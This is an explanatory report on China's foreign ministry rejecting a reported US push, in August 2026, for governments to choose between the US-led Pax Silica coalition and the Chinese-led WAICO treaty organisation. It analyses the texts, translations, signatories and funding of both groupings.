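# China's foreign ministry rejects US "bloc confrontation" push on AI (August 2026)

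## What Lin Jian said on 19 August 2026

On 19 August 2026 Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, told reporters in Beijing that all countries may choose their own partners in artificial intelligence (AI). He added that China opposes "bloc confrontation" over AI, using the Chinese government's term for dividing states into rival camps. A reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, had asked him about an American plan to make governments choose between a US-led AI grouping and a Chinese-led one. The plan had become public a few days earlier, when Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department. The ministry's official English text of the exchange is in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* (2026).

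The US-led grouping is Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition that the United States and six partners launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and models. At its second summit, in Washington in June 2026, 35 governments signed a broader text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (the AI Opportunity Statement).

The Chinese-led grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with its secretariat in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. A month later, The Next Web's article *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* put the number at 38.

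State Department officials addressed their draft to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. They wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Kazakhstan was then the only country Reuters knew to have joined both groupings.

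### Declarations and treaties

Governments have signed papers on both sides of this dispute, and the papers differ in legal force. A non-binding declaration records what its signatories intend to do. It normally needs no vote in parliament, and a government that later ignores it breaks no law, though it may lose goodwill or access to whatever the group offers. The Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement are both non-binding. Members of Pax Silica have access to shared investment opportunities, Reuters reported, while the Statement's signatories have agreed only symbolically on a common purpose with the United States.

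WAICO is based on a treaty, and a state normally joins a treaty in two steps. A minister or ambassador first signs the text to show that the country intends to join. The government then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, by formally accepting its obligations. The treaty enters into force once the required number of states have ratified it. Until a state ratifies, the treaty's terms do not bind it, although the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

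*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) records that China's assistant foreign minister watched representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026. News reports tend to blur the difference between signing and being a member. The Next Web calls the same countries both "members" and "signatories" in one sentence. The difference has some bearing on the draft letter, which objects to *membership* in a rival initiative. The passages Reuters quoted don't establish whether a signature alone would count.

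### The press conference and the weight of its answers

The foreign ministry holds a press conference on most weekdays, where a spokesperson takes questions from Chinese and foreign journalists. It publishes a transcript in Chinese and English, usually the same day. The English transcript for 19 August is marked 17:30, but Chinese media had reported the answer on AI before then. The state broadcaster CCTV published it at 15:23 in a report by 王 and 申 (2026), *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗*. The Paper (澎湃新闻) followed three minutes later with *美要求各方在美中人工智能生态系统中“选边站队”，外交部答澎湃：坚决反对搞阵营对抗* (2026). The web portal NetEase (网易) copied the official Chinese transcript from the ministry's site under the title *2026年8月19日外交部发言人林剑主持例行记者会* (2026). The early reports differ from the transcript by little more than a few grammatical particles, so it is probably close to what Lin said.

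The Paper, a state-owned outlet, asked the fifth of seven questions. Questions from such outlets often give a spokesperson a convenient opening. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 20, 2026* (2026), contains a clear example from the next day, when *China Daily* asked Lin about Western economists who reject the idea of a "China shock" and he agreed with them at some length. Nothing on the record shows that the ministry arranged The Paper's question, but Lin evidently had his answer ready, since much of its last sentence repeats a speech President Xi Jinping gave a month earlier.

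Spokespeople can also decline to answer, so it is informative when they choose to answer. On 19 August Lin told Nippon TV that he was not aware of a reported invitation to Japanese legislators and referred the reporter to other authorities. When AFP asked on 20 August about a possible meeting between the American and North Korean leaders, he said he would not comment. He answered the question about the draft letter in full, including a firm "opposes", and official media reported his answer as government policy. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered it in Chinese and English, and the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, reprinted the Chinese report, *外交部：坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队* (董 and 孙, 2026).

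Lin's answer can therefore fairly be read as the Chinese government's position, though it was a statement and not a decision. China had taken this position before. On 5 June, weeks before the AI Opportunity Statement existed, another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, was asked about Western talk of an AI race and the danger of bloc confrontation. She said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers, as Zhao reported in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (2026). China's embassy in Washington had also commented on the draft letter itself before Lin did. A *Global Times* article of 17 August, which 王 and 申 include as background, reports that the embassy told Reuters that China opposes politicising trade and technology and that such practices hold back AI development everywhere.

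### The answer, sentence by sentence

Lin's answer is four sentences long in the English transcript. It begins, "AI is the collective wisdom and precious asset shared by all humanity." The Chinese for "collective wisdom" is 智慧结晶, literally "crystallised wisdom", a set phrase for something that many people's thought has produced. Lin was making a moral claim that no country or group of countries has a special title to AI, and the rest of his answer builds on it. The sentence would be false as a statement about property, since companies own most AI chips and models.

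In his second sentence, Lin said that the international community expects wide cooperation on AI and that every country has a right to choose its own partners according to its national conditions and development needs. "National conditions" (国情) is a stock term in Chinese politics for the circumstances that entitle a country to follow its own path. Of the four sentences, this one responds most directly to the draft letter. The American drafters also wrote about choice, urging governments to "choose deliberately", by which they meant choosing one grouping. Lin's right to choose partners would presumably include choosing both, though he did not say so explicitly in either language.

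In the Chinese transcript, Lin defends the freedom to choose "cooperation partners" (合作伙伴). Some summaries wrongly say he also defended the freedom to choose AI models, but the word for models (模型) appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Partners and models are separate matters because different suppliers can provide different layers of an AI stack. The layers needed to run AI are energy, minerals, chips, data centres, networks, models and applications. A bank in Central Asia might use a local firm's application, which runs on a Chinese model in a data centre full of American chips. The term "AI ecosystems" in The Paper's question is looser and covers a stack together with the companies and governments around it. Pax Silica largely concerns the lower layers; the *Global Times* article lists critical minerals, energy, advanced manufacturing, semiconductors, AI infrastructure and logistics.

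At the model layer, much depends on who holds the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Some developers keep them on their own servers and sell access, so the developer or its government can cut a customer off. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it without asking permission and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Open-weight models are not always open-source in the strict sense, because developers may keep the training data and code private.

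Chinese companies have published many of the most widely used open-weight models. The Next Web, citing figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had over three billion downloads in six months. Google's Gemma had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's Llama had 227 million. Downloads are a rough measure, since one user can download a model many times, but the gap is wide. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models can reshape the world market without being the best if they are useful and easy to get.

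A country can therefore use a Chinese model without becoming China's partner, and the passages that Reuters quoted from the draft letter concern membership in initiatives, not software. Using a Chinese model may still create some dependence. According to a newsletter of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), countries that fine-tune a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 and build tools around it spread Chinese standards and do free development work for the underlying system. Lin came closer to this subject on 20 August, when he told *China Daily*, in a reply about trade, that China's "open-source and universally beneficial innovation" had given more countries affordable technology.

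The headlines came from the third sentence of Lin Jian's answer on 19 August: "China firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI."

The fourth is a list of hopes addressed to "all sides". Lin asked them to give up the "zero-sum mentality" (零和思维), the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and to "advocate solidarity". He also asked them to respect the digital sovereignty (数字主权) of all countries, meaning a state's claim to decide for itself about the technology, data and rules used in its territory. Governments define the term differently. The Next Web observed that in Europe it mostly means control over infrastructure and data, and less a right to be left alone by other governments. China's position paper for a United Nations meeting in New York in July linked digital sovereignty to each country's right to choose its own path of technological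 development. That paper is probably the closest recent official text to the freedom to choose models that some summaries attribute to Lin.

The list ends with "a just and equitable system for global AI governance", which would make AI a driver of shared prosperity and common security. Both phrases come from the keynote Xi gave in Shanghai on the morning of 17 July. The governance phrase is the keynote's exact title, as given in the ministry's bilingual transcript of that day, 外交部 (2026). The words about prosperity and security are in a passage of the speech that 第一财经 quotes beside its own report, *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗* (2026). Xi spoke the day after the first countries signed the WAICO agreement, so listeners who had followed those events could hear an allusion to the new organisation in Lin's words, although he did not mention it.

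### The Chinese wording and its translations

English versions of Lin's answer include the ministry's transcript, Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), and a short Reuters report by Wang and Lee (2026), *China urges respect for digital sovereignty in AI race*.

| Chinese | Literal sense | Chinese Foreign Ministry | Xinhua | Wang and Lee (Reuters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 选边站队 | pick a side and line up with it | "forcing countries to take sides" | "taking sides" | "taking sides" |
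| 阵营对抗 | confrontation between camps | "creating bloc confrontation" | "camp-based confrontation" | "forming camps" |
| 选择合作伙伴 | choose cooperation partners | "decide for themselves who they wish to partner with" | "choose their cooperation partners" | "choose its partners" |
| 和衷共济 | pull together in a common difficulty | "advocate solidarity" | "pursue solidarity and mutual benefit" | not in the report |
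| 公正合理 | just and reasonable | "just and equitable" | "fair and reasonable" | not in the report |

Most of these differences are matters of taste. "Bloc" and "camp" both translate 阵营, so "camp-based confrontation" in one article and "bloc confrontation" in another come from the same two Chinese words.

The ministry's English version uses "forcing," but the Chinese transcript has no word for it. Lin said that China opposes 搞选边站队, the practice of taking sides in general. The verb 搞 is an everyday word for doing something, here with a note of disapproval. The phrase covers a government that presses others to choose, and it could also cover one that gives in and lines up. In the ministry's English only the first is at fault, so the English is gentler on the 35 governments than the Chinese may be. Xinhua and Reuters kept closer to the Chinese, while *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026), from the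 Chinese business news group Caixin, also uses "forcing." The ministry's translators may have been making explicit what the question implied, since The Paper had asked about American pressure.

The versions also differ in emphasis. Wang and Lee open with digital sovereignty, which Lin mentioned in the middle of his last sentence. Xinhua's English report opens with the opposition to camps and leaves out the sentence about AI as a shared asset of humanity.

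### What he left out

Lin did not name the United States, Pax Silica, WAICO or Kazakhstan in his answer. The words "U.S." and "AI Opportunity Statement" appear in the transcript only because The Paper's reporter used them. Lin announced no countermeasure, and he neither asked the 35 governments to ignore the letter nor invited them to join anything.

Lin had been less cautious about Japan earlier in the same press conference. Answering a question from the *Global Times*, he named the Takaichi administration, accused it of whitewashing historical crimes and called its conduct a "blatant challenge to the postwar international order". He gave no reason for his milder tone on AI. A plausible one is that there was not yet an American act to condemn. Reuters had seen an undated draft and could not establish when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department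 would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

The Paper's reporter was careful to ask about a letter that the US government "plans to send" (拟致信). Some of the coverage was less careful. 直新闻's *人工智能还没改变世界 美国已急着用它改分阵营* (2026), a Chinese news item, says in its headline that the United States is writing to 35 countries, but in its text that it only plans to. Caixin described Lin as responding to "U.S. demands". The Next Web was still reporting the letter as unsent about a month after WAICO's founding.

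The question went further than the American draft in one respect, by asking Lin about an explicit choice between an American and a Chinese ecosystem. The draft leaves that choice implicit and names neither China nor WAICO. The Paper's reporter brought China in by citing an anonymous US official, who had told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". At the next day's press conference, reporters asked about trade, Iran and Korea, but not about the letter.

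## The American coalition: Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The draft letter behind Lin's answer is addressed to the signatories of one short text, the AI Opportunity Statement, but is about another, the Pax Silica Declaration. More governments signed the Statement, but a country becomes a member of Pax Silica by signing the Declaration. Reporters at the June summit sometimes confused the two.

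### From seven signatories to 25

Officials from seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia's Department of Industry published the text and the list of signatories the next day in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, sent guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. More governments signed in almost every month that followed.

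| Date | New signatories of the Declaration |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| February 2026 | India |
| March 2026 | Sweden |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines |
| May 2026 | Norway |
| June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
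| July 2026 | Italy |

That makes 25 countries plus the EU. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also counts 25 signatories by August. The total is 25 only if the Netherlands is left out, and its status is unclear. Dutch officials had taken part since December without signing, but at the June summit Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the country had officially joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Taiwan has not signed, but it endorsed the Declaration's principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*.

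The EU took longest to decide. Euronews (2026) reported that France and several other member states wanted to know who would govern the initiative and how it related to the G7. They also asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment screening. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour because they wanted the EU to be united in its dealings with Washington.

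The European Commission consulted the State Department and told member states that the Declaration was a political statement with no legal force and would not affect how the EU makes decisions. According to Agence Europe, the Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that it would guarantee the EU access to advanced chips without export restrictions. The Commission then signed for the whole EU, and in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) it described the step as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty".

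### Jacob Helberg

Helberg is the under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Jewish Insider calls him the project's architect. He previously served on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and wrote *The Wires of War*, a book about technology and the global struggle for power. His hosts at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, introduced him as a consistent voice on the risks China poses. He chaired the June summit, and much of what the public knows about the coalition's size and plans comes from his speeches and interviews.

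Helberg told the *Financial Times* that a new grouping was needed because the G7 and the G20 are not suited to managing an economy that AI is changing. He also contrasted "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" that some United Nations forums promote. He thought the UN approach risked "synchronized mediocrity", Startmag reported. He made this criticism in June, two months before Lin asked all sides to respect digital sovereignty.

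Helberg presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building and lending abroad, which he criticised for secrecy and debt traps. In other interviews he stressed that the coalition was loose, telling the Indian news agency IANS on 26 June that it "remains very flexible" and is meant to be "a two-way street" (Prokerala, *AI security*, 2026). The IANS interview took place about seven weeks before Reuters reported on the draft letter.

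### What the Declaration commits its signatories to

The Declaration's signatories promise little. They "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek", and the word "shall", which treaty drafters normally use to mark a duty, does not appear. They come closest to a promise in saying that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which commits them only to trying.

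Most of the text is about supply chains. The signatories encourage partnerships at every level of the AI stack, including frontier models (the most capable ones), and in transport logistics. They believe economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers. They also want to build "trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres.

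The more sensitive passages deal with trade and security. The signatories "understand the importance" of addressing non-market practices and believe governments must coordinate to protect investors from overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices). They consider cooperation important for enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate", and each government decides what is appropriate. The signatories do not name China, though American and European officials have used "overcapacity" and "non-market practices" about Chinese industry for years.

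The text creates no secretariat, budget, voting rule or deadline. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said in *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) that a senior civil servant, not a minister, represented the country at the signing.

NE Global printed a harsher version, which it called the complete Declaration. This version differs from the Australian text in several places.

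| Subject | Text published by Australia | Text published by NE Global |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | "excessive dependencies" | "coercive dependencies" |
| Overcapacity | "overcapacity" | "state-backed overcapacity" |
| Who threatens sensitive technology | not specified | "countries or entities of concern" |
| Whose non-market policies | not specified | "of third countries" |
| Networks to build | "trusted information networks" | "only trusted information networks" |

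NE Global's version also has a paragraph praising President Trump's economic diplomacy, which the Australian text lacks. The reason for the differences is unclear. The harsher version may be a draft that the partners softened before signing, since one sentence contains the garbled phrase "countries with countries or entities of concern", but that is a guess. The Australian wording is safer to rely on. The Government of Lithuania's online copy, *Pax Silica Declaration*, matches it except for one phrase about investment security.

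### Projects and money

Pax Silica mostly gives its members a place in joint projects. Helberg announced several at the June summit. One is Pax Pass, a platform meant to speed AI-related cargo through Panama with pre-approved processing, cargo checks and automated risk assessment (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Another is the Foundry School, for which Stanford University is to develop a curriculum in advanced manufacturing. The United States also plans "economic security zones", industrial areas for companies from partner countries, in the Philippines and Kazakhstan.

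Members also bring their own projects to the coalition. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has proposed a system that would continuously track where advanced American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. American officials worry that restricted chips will reach China through third countries, so such tracking could make it easier for the UAE to buy these chips.

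The largest sum on offer is $250 million. Helberg said on 23 March 2026 that the United States would put this money into an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). The consortium would also include the Japanese investor SoftBank, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. Helberg said its members would together manage up to $1 trillion in assets, but that total is not the amount they have agreed to spend. The American contribution would equal 0.025% of it.

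Three days later the State Department announced a Pax Silica Fund of the same size. In a statement quoted by LatestLY, it said that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money from foreign assistance. The wording is careful because Congress decides, through appropriations laws, what federal agencies may spend, so an agency that announces a fund is stating a plan. The department may already have had some foreign assistance money available, but this is not clear from the announcement.

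Pax Pass was a little further along. Helberg had promised $50 million for it, and in August the US State Department (2026) was inviting companies to apply for funding to build a "Silicon Highway", a system for verifying cargo and speeding it through customs in partner countries. So the department was still looking for a contractor when Reuters reported on the draft letter.

Access to American AI models was less certain than the Declaration's phrase "the full stack" might suggest. In the month of the summit, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, The National reported. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. A State Department representative said that promoting American technology and protecting it are compatible, and that the coalition rests on that understanding. Helberg said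 the government was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models to protect friends and partners from attack. That may be a good reason for caution, but partners could still lose access through an American decision in which they had no say.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) that the second summit took place on 25 and 26 June, and described the Statement's 35 signatories as "countries and regions". The ministry also published the Statement's text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The Statement is shorter than the Declaration and sets out three shared priorities.

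**Pro-innovation regulation.** The signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that advance innovation and investment. They "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. Helberg told the summit that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", but the Statement's wording is milder. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the Statement does not rank one above the other or call for the repeal of any law. It also does not cover testing models for danger, or AI safety in general.

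This priority has no counterpart in the Declaration, which does not address how governments should regulate AI. A government with strict AI laws could therefore sign the Declaration without contradicting its own policies, but might find the Statement harder to reconcile with them.

The signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement "plan to deepen cooperation" on supply chains, with joint research on energy, minerals, workforces and chips. They "will also explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. This clause bears most directly on competition with China, because the partner countries might otherwise buy a Chinese package. The text does not define "our AI stack", but American products would presumably form much of it, since few of the signatories make advanced chips or frontier models. The signatories undertake only to "explore" joint exports, so discussing them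 would arguably be enough to meet the commitment.

The Statement's signatories "seek to foster" an environment in which private companies drive AI, and "endeavor to facilitate" cross-border venture capital and research partnerships. They "intend to work together" on data centres, wider access to computing power and trusted AI models, "including both open and closed-source". The Statement uses the word "trusted" in six places and never defines it. Nothing in the text forbids a signatory from running a Chinese open-weight model, although American officials would probably not call such a model trusted.

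### The 35 signatories

The State Department published the full list of signatories on 26 June, MLex reported. The names had been public for seven weeks when The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) suggested in August that nobody outside Washington could know who the signatories were.

Japan, India, Qatar and the UAE signed both the Statement and the Declaration. India's signature was reported by the Indian news agency PTI in *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026), published by Deccan Chronicle. Bahrain signed only the Statement. Its ambassador in Washington signed alongside Helberg, according to *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (2026) on nasser.bh, the website of a Bahraini prince who attended. The article describes the Statement as a partnership between Bahrain and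 the United States and does not mention the other signatories.

At least eight of the Statement's 35 signatories, including Bahrain, had signed only the Statement, since the Declaration had at most 27 parties by August, counting the EU and the Netherlands. The number is higher if any party to the Declaration did not sign the Statement. The draft letter amounted to a condition of entry for these governments, which had never joined Pax Silica, while for those that had signed the Declaration it concerned a group they already belonged to.

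Some reports confuse the two groups. Middle East AI News correctly says that Bahrain had not been admitted to Pax Silica, but a few lines later says the coalition has grown to 35 members.

### Whether either text rules out a second membership

Neither text contains a clause about membership of other organisations. Signatories do not promise to stay out of a rival grouping or to consult partners before joining one, and there is no procedure for removing a signatory that joins one. State Department officials nevertheless wrote in the draft letter that signing the Declaration is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

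The Declaration's general aims are the best support for their reading. A government that has agreed to reduce excessive dependencies and help protect sensitive technology might act against those aims if it tied its data centres to Chinese suppliers or gave a Chinese institution access to restricted chips. Joining an international organisation does neither in itself, though membership could lead to either, depending on the organisation. Even NE Global's harsher version, with its "only trusted information networks", restricts what signatories build, not which organisations they can join.

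However, after consulting the US State Department, the European Commission told member states that Pax Silica would not infringe on the EU's "internal processes or decision-making", Agence Europe reported. A rule about which other bodies a member may join would be hard to reconcile with that American assurance, at least in the EU's case.

But the lack of a legal bar gives members only limited protection. Because the Declaration is non-binding, they have no right to stay in the coalition or share in its projects. The United States could stop inviting a country to summits, or leave it out of the fund, without breaking any agreement. The letter therefore proposed a condition that the texts did not contain but did not prevent the United States from adding.

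### Supporters and critics before the letter

Early critics mostly objected to who was missing and how little the founders had decided. *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, from ORF America, a Washington think tank with Indian roots, called the choice of partners "a bit haphazard", since India was absent and Canada, Taiwan and the EU were only guests. The summit also took place the same week the US government announced it would let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, a decision that seemed inconsistent with the coalition's aim of securing the AI supply chain. India and the EU have since joined, which partly answers the complaint about membership, but Canada had still not signed by August.

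An article from Australia's Lowy Institute described the first summit as "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation", and said the vagueness gave Australia a chance to shape the initiative while it could. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* also gave a hopeful assessment, but raised the question of whether the Declaration would change how governments and companies invest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators in India feared a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

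Criticism in France was sharper and included the charge of "colonisation", according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. European critics thought signing would lock the continent into an AI stack and an export-control regime designed in Washington. Supporters replied that Europe does not make enough advanced chips to manage alone and would do better to influence the rules from inside. Their argument depends on members having a real say, but the Declaration provides no voting or other procedure for members to influence the rules.

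The Philippines remained in the coalition even though, according to one of its officials, it had refused American requests about the planned economic security zone. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the government agency responsible for the zone's site, said in May 2026 that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippine government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he had wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups had already opposed the project because they feared losing land.

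After the June summit, Jeffrey Bean, a technology policy fellow at ORF America, gave a friendlier assessment in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He called Pax Silica the best-placed initiative of its kind and praised its "hub-and-spoke" design, in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner to draw on that partner's strengths. He still found "few tangible outcomes to date" beyond the AI Opportunity Statement. The most concrete project he discusses is Pax Pass, for which his article gives the American request as $50 billion, evidently a slip for $50 million.

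Bean wanted to see signed investments, contracts to buy minerals and specific sums in congressional appropriations by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026. He warned that if partners saw no clear benefits, the effort to keep China and Russia from dominating AI supply chains would suffer, and countries might turn to AI he considered less secure.

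## The Chinese-led organisation: WAICO

The Chinese government chose a treaty, a more formal instrument than the American declarations. It proposed a permanent organisation in July 2025, spent a year preparing the treaty, and signed it with 28 other governments in Shanghai three weeks after the June Pax Silica summit.

### From a proposal to a treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the plan on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair with academic and diplomatic meetings. He said China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries took part in that year's conference, as did Amandeep Singh Gill, a United Nations under-secretary-general.

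Xi raised the plan on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, with the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes China and the United States. He hoped the organisation would supply "public goods" in AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. President Trump did not stay for the leaders' sessions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington, describes Xi's proposal as a way of positioning China as the champion of AI cooperation among many countries.

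The United States launched Pax Silica six weeks after Xi's speech and more than four months after Li's, so WAICO cannot have begun as an answer to it. Chinese officials may still have had the American coalition in mind later. On 17 June 2026, eight days before the second Pax Silica summit opened, they told a press conference in Beijing that they were speeding up preparations for WAICO. CGTN (2026), the international channel of Chinese state television, presented the plan as a response to the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), which wanted help to close the "digital and intelligent divide".

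No other government had formally announced that it would join WAICO until the day of the signing, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

### The conference of July 2026

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed for China on 16 July, the day before the 2026 conference began. Xi opened the conference in person for the first time. It lasted until 20 July and drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, as well as 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore attended without signing.

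Xi announced the new organisation in his speech and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Lin Jian summarised the speech's four general points about AI that evening: countries should innovate in the open; be more aware of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable"; let civilisations learn from one another; and improve global governance together (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Xi spoke as the leader of a country with a strong AI industry. China's core AI businesses were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

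That headline was premature, because no country had ratified the agreement in July. China was the first to do so, in November, as Xinhua later reported. Two days after the headline, Xinhua reported more precisely in Chinese that the agreement laid a political and legal foundation for the organisation's future *formal* establishment (正式成立), and that China and the other founders would work to get it running soon. Whether the organisation is the "first", as Xinhua wrote, also depends on the definition, because the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 members launched in 2020, brings governments together too, though it is not based on a treaty.

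### What the agreement contains

Chinese officials publicised the signing widely but hardly publicised the text of the agreement. The foreign ministry's announcement of the signing ceremony (2026) described the treaty in one paragraph and did not attach it. The legislature's ratification decision, which the Chinese press printed in full in November, is a single sentence that names the treaty without reproducing it. The full text may be available elsewhere, but most of the circulated information about its contents comes from summaries.

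Xinhua's report of 19 July is the longest of these. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds a short list of functions. Post-Soviet states coordinate communications policy through the RCC, and six of its members had just signed.

| Subject | What the summaries contain |
|---|---|
| Aim | International cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
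| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai |
| Functions | Harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, supporting open source |
| Organs | The treaty sets out a structure; no details |
| Voting | The treaty sets out decision-making procedures; no details |
| Joining | The treaty deals with membership; no conditions or procedure |
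| Leaving | Nothing |
| Funding | Nothing |
| Entry into force | Nothing |
| Membership of other bodies | Joining does not affect cooperation with third parties |

The gaps are mostly in the parts of a treaty that decide who controls an organisation. Xinhua reported that members will respect "sovereign equality" (主权平等) and make decisions through consultation. This may suggest one vote for each country or decisions by consensus, but it does not rule out greater powers for some members, since the UN Charter also affirms the sovereign equality of its members and gives five of them a veto in the Security Council.

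The lack of information about leaving matters less for now, because a country that has only signed can tell the others that it does not intend to ratify. This ends its duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It would be less clear how a government that had ratified could withdraw.

The official position on membership of other bodies is fairly clear. Xinhua reported that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining it neither affects a country's cooperation with third parties nor places "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. Xinhua attributed this to unnamed "relevant parties" and did not quote an article of the treaty, and the word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that someone considers necessary. But the report appeared about four weeks before the American draft letter became public, so it was not a reply to the letter.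 The position also fits Kazakhstan's case, since the country signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and China still accepted its signature to the WAICO treaty in July.

### Who signed, and who stayed away

The foreign ministry named only five of the other 28 countries in its announcement. Stan, following Reuters, named five more and gave a count by region. The RCC listed its own members. On 31 July, CCTV reported eight later signatures.

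| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Ten countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

Reuters' regional figures add up to 29 only if its 12 Asian countries do not include China, so the table counts China as a thirteenth. The eight later signatures bring the total to 37. The Next Web counted 38 in mid-August, which implies that one more country had signed by then. Dominica is the Caribbean island state, not the Dominican Republic, although Fudan University gives its envoy the title "Dominican Ambassador".

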